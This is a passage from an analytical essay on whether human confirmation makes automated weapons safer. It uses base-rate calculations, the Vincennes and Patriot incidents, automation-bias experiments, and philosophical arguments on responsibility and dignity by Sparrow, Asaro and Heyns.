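A calculation with invented rates illustrates how far an operator can correct the software's errors. Suppose 100,000 people come near a border fence and 100 of them are attackers. If the software flags 95% of the attackers and 1% of everyone else, it raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are right. If an operator then checks every alarm, approves all the correct ones and rejects 90% of the false ones, she still approves about 100 harmless people along with the 95 attackers.

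The second column of the table applies the same rates to 1,000 objects over a base under drone attack, 900 of them hostile.

| | People near the fence | Objects over the base |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100 of 100,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Correct alarms | 95 | 855 |
| False alarms | 999 | 1 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 9% | 99.9% |
| False alarms the operator approves | about 100 | 0 or 1 |
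| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 51% | about 0.1% at most |

The software is equally good in both places, but almost everyone near the fence is harmless, while most objects over the base are attacking it.

At the fence, the operator saves about 900 people whom an automatic gun would have shot, but the gun would still shoot more innocent people than attackers. She would have to reject 99.5% of the false alarms to bring the share of wrong targets down to 5%. A second operator as good as the first could reduce the remaining 100 mistakes to about ten, but only if the two made their mistakes independently. If both look at the same blurred picture of a man with a spade, the second will probably repeat the first one's error.

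Over the base, the operator can prevent at most one mistaken shot. Preventing it may still matter greatly if the object is a helicopter, but she would have to notice it among 855 correct alarms, with perhaps only seconds for each. She also can't act on the 45 hostile drones the software misses, because it never shows them to her.

### Vincennes and the rejected data

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a nearby airport. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. The captain ordered his crew to fire, and two missiles killed all 290 people aboard.

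*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but that the crew rejected this under extreme stress. That may be a little too simple, because the recorded data showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, and somebody still had to conclude that it was an airliner. Sailors instead reported that it was descending towards the ship.

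Arkin cites the case as an example of scenario fulfilment, and it supports him. A human had to approve the shot, the flight lasted about seven minutes, and the machine's data were more accurate than the crew's beliefs. But an automatic system following a simple rule for firing at unidentified aircraft could also have shot down the airliner, because the plane was approaching the ship and did not answer radio warnings.

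*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) accepts that human error played a part in the accident, but argues that decisions by procurement officials and contractors about how to develop the software were central. The ship's large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Sailors had to work this out in the middle of a battle by comparing changing numbers on a small read-out, where the correct information was easy to miss.

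### Patriot and the accepted error

The crew of an American Patriot battery made the opposite mistake in 2003, when they accepted a wrong classification and shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen. The bomber was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the battery identified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

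The British inquiry found several causes. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had failed. Hansard (2004) also records that the Patriot software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too wide, and that the rules of engagement did not adequately protect a friendly aircraft whose identification equipment had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) adds training and firing doctrine. It says the battery was in "autonomous mode", which refers to the battery's communications and doesn't mean that the missiles fired by themselves.

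*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures. That finding clears the crew but casts doubt on human confirmation as a safeguard. The crew believed a missile was about to hit them, the identification signal was missing, and their rules allowed them to fire. They could have refused, but they had little information that would have given them a reason to.

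In the second accident, on 2 April, a Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy fighter. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes both accidents partly to failures in automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of relying on the automated settings. By some accounts, an officer in the second case had ordered only that the launchers be ready, but the system was set to automatic and fired. If so, this death is evidence against careless use of automatic fire, not against human confirmation.

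The general in charge of Army air defence asked researchers to examine the crews' performance. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that he worried about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". That criticism is only partly fair to the crew that shot down the Tornado. They could have been more sceptical, but scepticism is of limited use without another way to check the system's output. Hawley (2017), the psychologist who led the Army's later work on vigilance among Patriot crews, describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures.

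### What experiments have measured

Horowitz, who had also worked on the Pentagon's directive, and Kahn studied this kind of trust in 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds they had ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds for each picture and some features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

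Participants who received advice changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in the technology, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people trust AI too much. Participants also changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds.

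Changing an answer to match the AI's advice was not always a mistake, because the advice was often right. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would average 2.5. Someone that unsure has good reason to listen to an adviser described as well tested. The experiment is therefore better evidence of when people defer to AI than of when they defer too much.

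Kahn and her colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed the AI in switching to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the rates estimated with the paper's model were about 8% and 18%.

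Cadets also paid more attention to testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it wasn't, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may be the reason, but it is hard to be sure because the cadets were volunteers, knew more about AI and took the test three years after the civilians. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct during practice against 52%, though the statistical model adjusts for this.

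The paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That would be a serious problem for an operator who had to stop a real attack, but the figure may be misleading. The number of trials suggests that it includes cases in which the participant's first answer already matched the advice, and keeping that answer isn't rejecting the advice.

Neither experiment put participants in danger or kept them awake all night. Participants also gave their own answer before they received advice. With aided target recognition, the operator sees the software's proposal first, which probably makes it harder to disagree with.

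A crew's experience with accurate software may make this worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and her colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 correct alarms may not check the 501st properly. More accurate software therefore gives her fewer errors to catch, but may also make her more likely to miss them.

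### Three reports that agreed

Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a mistake he made about 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was following his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

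Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor data and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he wants it only to inform a human, who would still make the decision. He writes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but that close combat on the ground requires judgement about context and intention. A child crouching by a road, for example, might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

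Ramos's story describes several people confirming a target and being wrong, so it doesn't prove his point on its own, and Arkin could use it just as well. To support human judgement, Ramos has to rely on his argument that a machine would do worse in the confusion of a ground battle. That seems right for a machine that decides from pictures alone, though he offers no comparison between machines and people.

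The story is better evidence that people can agree without having checked independently. Ramos could learn from the intercepts that the enemy was near, but not necessarily who was at the place his men were watching. The snipers and machine-gunners were all tired, had been fighting for hours and expected an attack. Each report probably made the next one easier to believe. A reliable map of the other Rangers' positions could have helped more than another person watching the same slope.

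### What makes confirmation more than a button press

Operators need time to examine a target, and armies can give them more by placing sensors further out or obstacles in the road. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes an officer who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by AI, including 30 for the legal adviser. Operators facing drones have only seconds. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists in 2024 that colleagues had approved some AI-generated targets in Gaza after about 20 seconds. The Israeli army rejected the journalists' account, and Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of approvals within seconds are probably wrong. However long the approvals took, more time would help only if the officers had something else to check.

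Independent information comes from a source that can be right when the software is wrong. The Australian article proposes that the legal adviser ask whether the target is lawful on evidence held "independent of the AI". For a gun, that evidence could come from a drone looking from another side, a call to the neighbouring unit or a shouted challenge. A confidence score is not independent, because it comes from the same software as the alarm. The article also proposes that a second person authorise the riskier strikes. At a gun, that person should ideally have another source of information and give an opinion before hearing the first person's.

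Training should cover the software's mistakes as well as its controls. A crew could practise on recordings in which the detector labels a spade as a rifle or follows the wrong man behind a wall. Crews need to know when the software performs badly, for instance in snow or at long range. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that Kahn and her colleagues cite, the most effective designs encourage people to question and verify the software's answers. Explanations that are too simple or very demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

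Workload depends on how quickly the alarms arrive. If the 1,094 alarms at the fence came over a year, the operator would have about three a day and could investigate each one properly. If they came in a single ten-hour night, she would get one every 33 seconds. An army should limit how many alarms each operator handles and add operators when the number of alarms rises. If the alarms still come too fast, the gun should not fire in response to any that nobody has examined, at least when the targets are people.

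Finally, the operator must be free to refuse, which she is not if the rules tell her to fire whenever the software classifies something as a threat. The Australian article ends with a reminder to officers, "You can say no". Refusing is hard, because an operator who wrongly rejects an alarm may see her friends die, while one who wrongly approves it can say that she followed the computer. Her orders should therefore state that she may refuse when in doubt, and her superiors should not punish her for a reasonable refusal that turns out badly.

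Commanders can change shifts and orders fairly quickly, but not the sensors or the screen layout. The policy report *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. It recommends that developers disclose the relevant design choices before the military awards a contract.

An army can also measure whether its operators check targets before confirming them. In an exercise without live ammunition, it could mix farmers, returning patrols and surrendering soldiers among the attackers, let the software propose some of them as targets, and count how many of those the crew reject. The test should run at both the start and end of a long shift, and should include enough correct alarms for the crew to start trusting the machine. Armies don't seem to have published such results for any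 gun that requires human confirmation.

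## Responsibility and dignity

Some philosophers and lawyers would object to a gun that fires automatically even if an exercise showed that it shot fewer harmless people than a gun with an operator. They argue that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths it caused, that it would violate the dignity of the people it killed, or that a machine can't kill for the right reasons. An army's duty to protect its own soldiers and civilians is a reason to use the gun despite these objections.

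### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence. It deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding them as prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when an artificial intelligence does it.

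Sparrow starts from the premise that fighting a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths. If nobody can be, he says, an army treats its enemies "like vermin", and their relatives never learn who killed them or why. Courts also can't deter war crimes if they have nobody to prosecute. He accepts that an accident may leave nobody to blame, and rules out only weapons that typically have this result.

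The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong target, the buyer accepted that risk. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after the children leave home.

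The commander seems a better candidate for responsibility, since an officer who orders artillery fire answers for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this comparison works for a weapon that is merely unpredictable but fails once a machine really chooses its own targets. The officer's orders then no longer determine what the machine does, so he thinks it would be unfair to punish the officer for it.

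The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that people can hold a machine responsible only if they can punish it, and that punishment requires real suffering. If they punished a machine that turned out to be innocent, they would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it. Such a machine would count as a person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person at risk. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends punishing robots, but no gun now on sale could be aware of being punished. Sparrow expects military robots to resemble child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to bear the blame.

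He concludes that these weapons are unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. But he concedes that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The same seems true of today's turrets. Developers normally train a detector before delivery and then leave it fixed, so it doesn't learn in the field. An individual error can still surprise the crew, but testers can measure how often the detector goes wrong.

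*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's responsibility gap and finds the assumptions behind it incoherent. They do seem to be in tension. If the machine truly decides to kill, it is odd to say that it bears no responsibility, and if it only carries out a program, then people made the decision. Sparrow answers with the example of child soldiers, because a ten-year-old can make decisions without being fully to blame for them. But a turret that fires when a target-recognition score passes 0.7 is much more like a tripwire than a child.

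### When the turret kills a farmer

The replies to Sparrow are easier to judge in a case where everybody has done their job. Suppose an army has ordered civilians out of a valley, and the police have searched the houses and found them empty. An officer sets a turret to fire at anyone with a rifle on one stretch of road for six hours. Testers have checked the detector, and the manual warns that it can't tell farmers from soldiers. That night a farmer carrying his rifle comes back to feed his cows, and the turret kills him.

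The software worked as its makers had promised. The officer would be to blame if somebody had told him that farmers were slipping back at night, or if he could easily have asked. If he had no reason to expect anyone, he made a reasonable mistake. In that case nobody is guilty, just as nobody would be if he had shelled the road on the same information and killed the same man. Sparrow's principle allows for such accidents.

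If a turret firing without human confirmation mistakenly kills ten farmers in a month, the officer who switches it on the next night knows what is likely to happen, provided that somebody has counted the deaths and told him. As the deaths add up, they can no longer be considered accidents, and responsibility for them becomes clearer.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command solves Sparrow's problem because it already distributes responsibility between ranks. That works well for the officer's choice of road and hours, but less well in law. Christof Heyns, then the UN expert on unlawful killings, pointed out in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that commanders answer for subordinates only if they knew or should have known of a planned crime and failed to act. This rule is hard to apply to a turret, which doesn't plan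 crimes. A prosecutor could instead treat the officer as the attacker and the turret as his weapon, but the International Criminal Court's statute covers attacks "intentionally" directed at civilians, so an officer who was only careless might escape liability.

Heyns also considered assigning responsibility in advance. In this case, the army would name the responsible officer in writing before he switched the turret on. His signature can't make him guilty of a death he had no reason to foresee, and punishing him for it would be the injustice that Sparrow describes. But an officer who knows he will have to explain every death is more likely to ask beforehand whether anybody has left cows behind. After a death, investigators would know whom to call, and the farmer's widow would know whose decision it was.

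For this to be fair, the officer needs the authority to refuse and enough information to decide. He can't answer for images that a company labelled two years earlier. Heyns mentions splitting responsibility among the people involved, so that the maker might answer for the error rates it promised and the officer for the place and time. The danger is that each shows that their own part was in order. Something like this can happen even when a human confirms the target, as with the British Tornado, where inquiries blamed software, rules and training but cleared the crew that fired. Sparrow asked whether a pilot who fires because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile is really responsible for the result.

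The report to the UN Human Rights Council makes two further suggestions that would help the widow more than a trial would. One is to record every use of the weapon and review the footage of every lethal use, whoever died. The other is to pay for civilian deaths even when nobody has broken the law, as some countries did in Afghanistan. With these measures, the replies to Sparrow seem good enough for a turret with fixed software, limited hours and a named officer, but they would be much weaker for a gun that kept learning after delivery.

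They also leave the widow with a strange answer when she asks why her husband died. An operator could describe what she saw him do and what she feared, but the officer never made a decision about this man, so he can only explain why he thought the road was empty.

### The demand for a human decision

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Peter Asaro (2012) argues that autonomous weapons are wrong because no human makes the decision to use lethal force. He holds that people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has judged the attack legitimate "in each and every case", because the law of war consists of principles that somebody has to interpret. A judge has to consider the evidence and the arguments on both sides before sentencing someone. In Asaro's view, a program that reached the same verdicts would not be doing justice, however accurate it was.

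The comparison with a court fits shootings by police or border guards better than shootings in battle. Soldiers in battle may kill enemy soldiers without a hearing, and few people would say this denies the enemy a fair trial. A border guard or police officer has no such permission and must judge what each person is doing. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes Heyns's description of unmanned force in law enforcement as an "affront to human dignity".

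Heyns extended the objection to enemy soldiers. He asked whether it might be wrong for machines to decide whom to kill even if they obeyed the law and saved lives on average. He thought a human being should make that decision and take responsibility for each death. "Machines lack morality and mortality", he wrote, so they should not have power over life and death. He called this consideration overriding, meaning that no number of saved lives could outweigh it.

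Amanda Sharkey's *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018) draws on an earlier report to distinguish two claims about dignity. The first is that people who kill have a duty to think before they take a life, which an army could violate even if the victim never knew. The second is that the victim should be able to appeal to another person's humanity. *Crimes of dispassion* adds that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as their targets, partly by making killing routine.

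Asaro writes that a badly trained person who has to approve a stream of targets quickly "may be no better than an automaton", and he considers it unethical to design a system that puts someone in that position. His principle therefore rules out some guns that require human confirmation, not only those that fire without it.

### Shells, mines and a glance at a screen

The obvious reply is that soldiers have long killed people without judging each case. An artillery crew shells a wood without knowing who is in it. The philosopher Patrick Lin, an invited speaker at the Geneva talks, observes in Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) that armies don't ask soldiers to weigh up every shot. Sparrow argued in *Robots and respect* (2016) that autonomous weapons, unlike accepted ones, fail to show respect for enemy soldiers. A reply with the same main title, *Robots and Respect*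 (2016), dismisses that distinction as illusory.

A turret that fires without human confirmation differs from a shell, though. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) describes weapons whose sensors and target profiles, rather than their users, determine the specific time and place at which force is applied. An artillery officer who orders a wood shelled chooses both. He may know nothing about the people in it, but he can cancel the order if he learns that a family is sheltering there. An officer who leaves a turret on overnight doesn't know whether it will fire at all.

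Mines resemble the turret more closely, since the victim sets them off, but most states have banned anti-personnel mines. Sparrow and Heyns both treat the absence of a human decision as part of what makes mines wrong. Still, most of the campaign against mines concerned the farmers and children who lost legs, sometimes decades after a war. A turret that an army switches off and takes home doesn't pose that lasting danger.

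It is unclear what the victim gains from a human decision. Suppose an operator looks at a farmer through a thermal camera for one second and approves the shot. The farmer dies just as he would have if a machine had decided, and he never knows that anyone looked. The operator's look was worth something to him only if it might have led her to hold fire. But if the aim is to improve his chance of survival, a machine that made fewer mistakes would have done more for him.

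A human can also show mercy. The law allows a soldier to shoot a sleeping enemy sentry, but the soldier may see that he is only 18 and decide to capture him or leave him alone. Heyns feared that machines built to meet the law's minimum would never show more restraint than it requires. Engineers could program some restraint, such as not firing at people who are running away, but they can't list every case in which a decent person would hold back. Heyns admits that human discretion also allows for cruelty, and nobody seems to have measured whether mercy or cruelty is more common among operators of remote weapons.

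According to Sharkey, the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, the main critic of the dignity argument, doesn't accept that a weapon demeans civilians simply because a machine makes the decision. In his view, their dignity suffers when they live in constant dread or when an army uses them merely as a means, and remote-controlled missiles can harm it in the same ways. He is less concerned about soldiers, who know what war involves and may be able to opt out. This reasoning is unconvincing for conscripts, who make up much of the army in both Koreas.

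Sharkey thinks that autonomous weapons offend against human dignity, but that other weapons do too, and that people disagree too much about what dignity means for a ban to depend on it. She prefers to argue that machines can't understand what people are doing. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends putting dignity first, since better recognition software would weaken any case based on protecting civilians. That gives campaigners a good reason to want the dignity argument to succeed, but it doesn't make the argument stronger. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, a basic obstacle to the argument is that opponents haven't agreed on any feature that all these weapons share, that no other weapon has, and that always offends dignity.

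A turret with several settings complicates the problem. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) discusses an armed aircraft that can fly with or without a remote operator. If it kills someone, only the person who set the switch knows whether a violation has occurred. The article grants that an undiscovered wrong is still a wrong, as when a peeping Tom is never caught. But a law against autonomous killings would be hard to enforce without a record of the gun's mode at each shot.

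Asaro's and Heyns's position is hardest to defend when human operators would kill more people by mistake than automatic guns would. Suppose operators along a border would mistakenly kill 50 harmless people a year and automatic guns would kill 40. If keeping a human decision matters above all else, the army must keep the operators, and ten more people die each year. It would be hard to justify those deaths to the families by appealing to dignity. Asaro would avoid the choice by having the software advise the operators. If they prevent more mistaken shootings than they add, fewer than 40 people die and a human still decides. This is the right answer wherever an operator has time to look, as is usually the case at a border. It fails when waiting is deadly, but Heyns objects in his report to losing deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible", which suggests that he saw this limit too.

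### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, offer another explanation for the common aversion to autonomous weapons. They argue that nobody can write moral judgement down as rules for a machine to follow, and that a machine cannot act for the right reasons even if it does the right thing.

An example shows the appeal of the second argument. Two gunners each shoot an attacker who is about to throw a grenade into a bus. One fires to save the passengers, and the other has waited all week for an excuse to kill someone. The result is the same, yet most people would think worse of the second gunner and would rather not have him at a checkpoint. A turret also lacks a good reason to fire, because it has no reasons at all. *Non-conscious on conscious violence* makes a related proposal to base the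 objection on machines' lack of consciousness.

But part of the objection to the second gunner is practical, because a man who wants to kill will eventually shoot somebody he shouldn't. That concern doesn't apply to a turret, which has no wish to kill. A turret lacks good reasons in the same way a bullet does, and nobody expects a bullet to have them. The reasons that matter seem to be those of the people who built the turret, placed it and switched it on, and those reasons may be good or bad. Lin also thinks it makes little sense to expect machines to act for the right reasons, and *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both of the 2015 arguments.

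The argument about rules has more practical force. As with Noel Sharkey's similar objection, neural networks avoid the need for written rules but still need facts that a picture may not show. The objection is therefore about how well the machine judges, and it wouldn't apply to a machine that judged better than people.

Even if both arguments succeed, they show less than Heyns claims. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* describes their conclusion as "pro tanto", meaning it counts against the weapons but other considerations can outweigh it. An army that could save many lives with an automatic gun might still be right to use one.

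### The duty to spare one's own side

One of those considerations comes from Bradley Strawser, who also co-wrote the 2015 paper. In 2010 he argued that armies have a duty to use uncrewed aircraft, because a commander should not order soldiers to run a deadly risk that achieves nothing. If a remotely flown aircraft can do a justified job as well as a crewed one, the pilot's risk is needless, and the commander should remove it.

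This is a convincing argument for remote guns, as long as the operator can still see well enough. But like Fedorov's argument about saving soldiers' lives, it doesn't show that the army should replace the operator with software. Asaro points out that remote control already takes soldiers out of immediate danger, and automatic fire can't make them any safer.

Automatic fire can protect other people, however. When a drone appears over trees 200 metres from a vehicle, the crew may die while the operator looks at it. Taking that risk achieves very little, because she will rarely find a reason to hold fire. Here Strawser's principle does support automatic fire. The duty to protect civilians also supports it if the drone is heading for a block of flats.

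When the target is a person, the delay for human confirmation gives the operator a chance to recognise that the person is a farmer. Suppose automatic fire would save two soldiers a year along a line of posts but kill three farmers. Requiring human confirmation would put the soldiers at serious risk, but the risk wouldn't be needless, because it would protect the farmers. The law of war also expects soldiers to accept some danger to check their targets. Heyns warned that autonomous weapons were likely to shift the risks of war onto the other side's soldiers and civilians. An army that has already moved its operators behind armour has less excuse for shifting those risks.

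Heyns, like Arkin, notes in his report that a robot can risk waiting and "can shoot second", a phrase he takes from an earlier author. He suggests that a weapon set only to return fire might satisfy the law on a traditional battlefield. Such a gun would respond to what people did, not what they carried, so it would spare a farmer walking home. It might still kill a farmer who fired at a wild dog near the gun, or a friendly patrol shooting at somebody else. It also couldn't protect soldiers beside it from the first shot.

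### What changes when the target is a drone

Most of these objections depend on someone being killed. Heyns (2017) acknowledges that autonomous weapons could attack objects, but limits his argument to force against people. *Human Dignity in an Age of Autonomous Weapons* also focuses on attacks on humans. The table compares a drone with nobody aboard to a person on foot.

| Argument | Automatic fire at a drone | Automatic fire at a person |
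|---|---|---|
| Somebody must answer for the death | Applies only if the gun kills someone by mistake | Applies to every death |
| A human must judge the case | Does not apply to the drone | Applies, even to enemy soldiers |
| A machine cannot act for the right reasons | Hardly matters, since destroying a drone needs little moral justification | Applies, if the argument works at all |
| An army must spare its own side | Favours automatic fire when time is too short to confirm | Mostly favours remote guns, with the operator kept |

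Crewed aircraft and tanks belong in the right-hand column because the people inside can be killed. The dignity argument is therefore stricter than the Red Cross proposal, which would let a gun fire automatically at a tank. Asaro suggests that a treaty could debate exemptions for borderline cases such as missile defences. Such an exemption would be easy to defend if it covered only uncrewed targets.

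A machine gun that fires only at drones can still kill a woman two kilometres away with a stray bullet. The arguments about dignity and right reasons have little bearing on her death, because no machine chose her as a target. The officer who decided to put the gun there is fairly clearly responsible, because he could have seen from a map that there was a town behind the drones.
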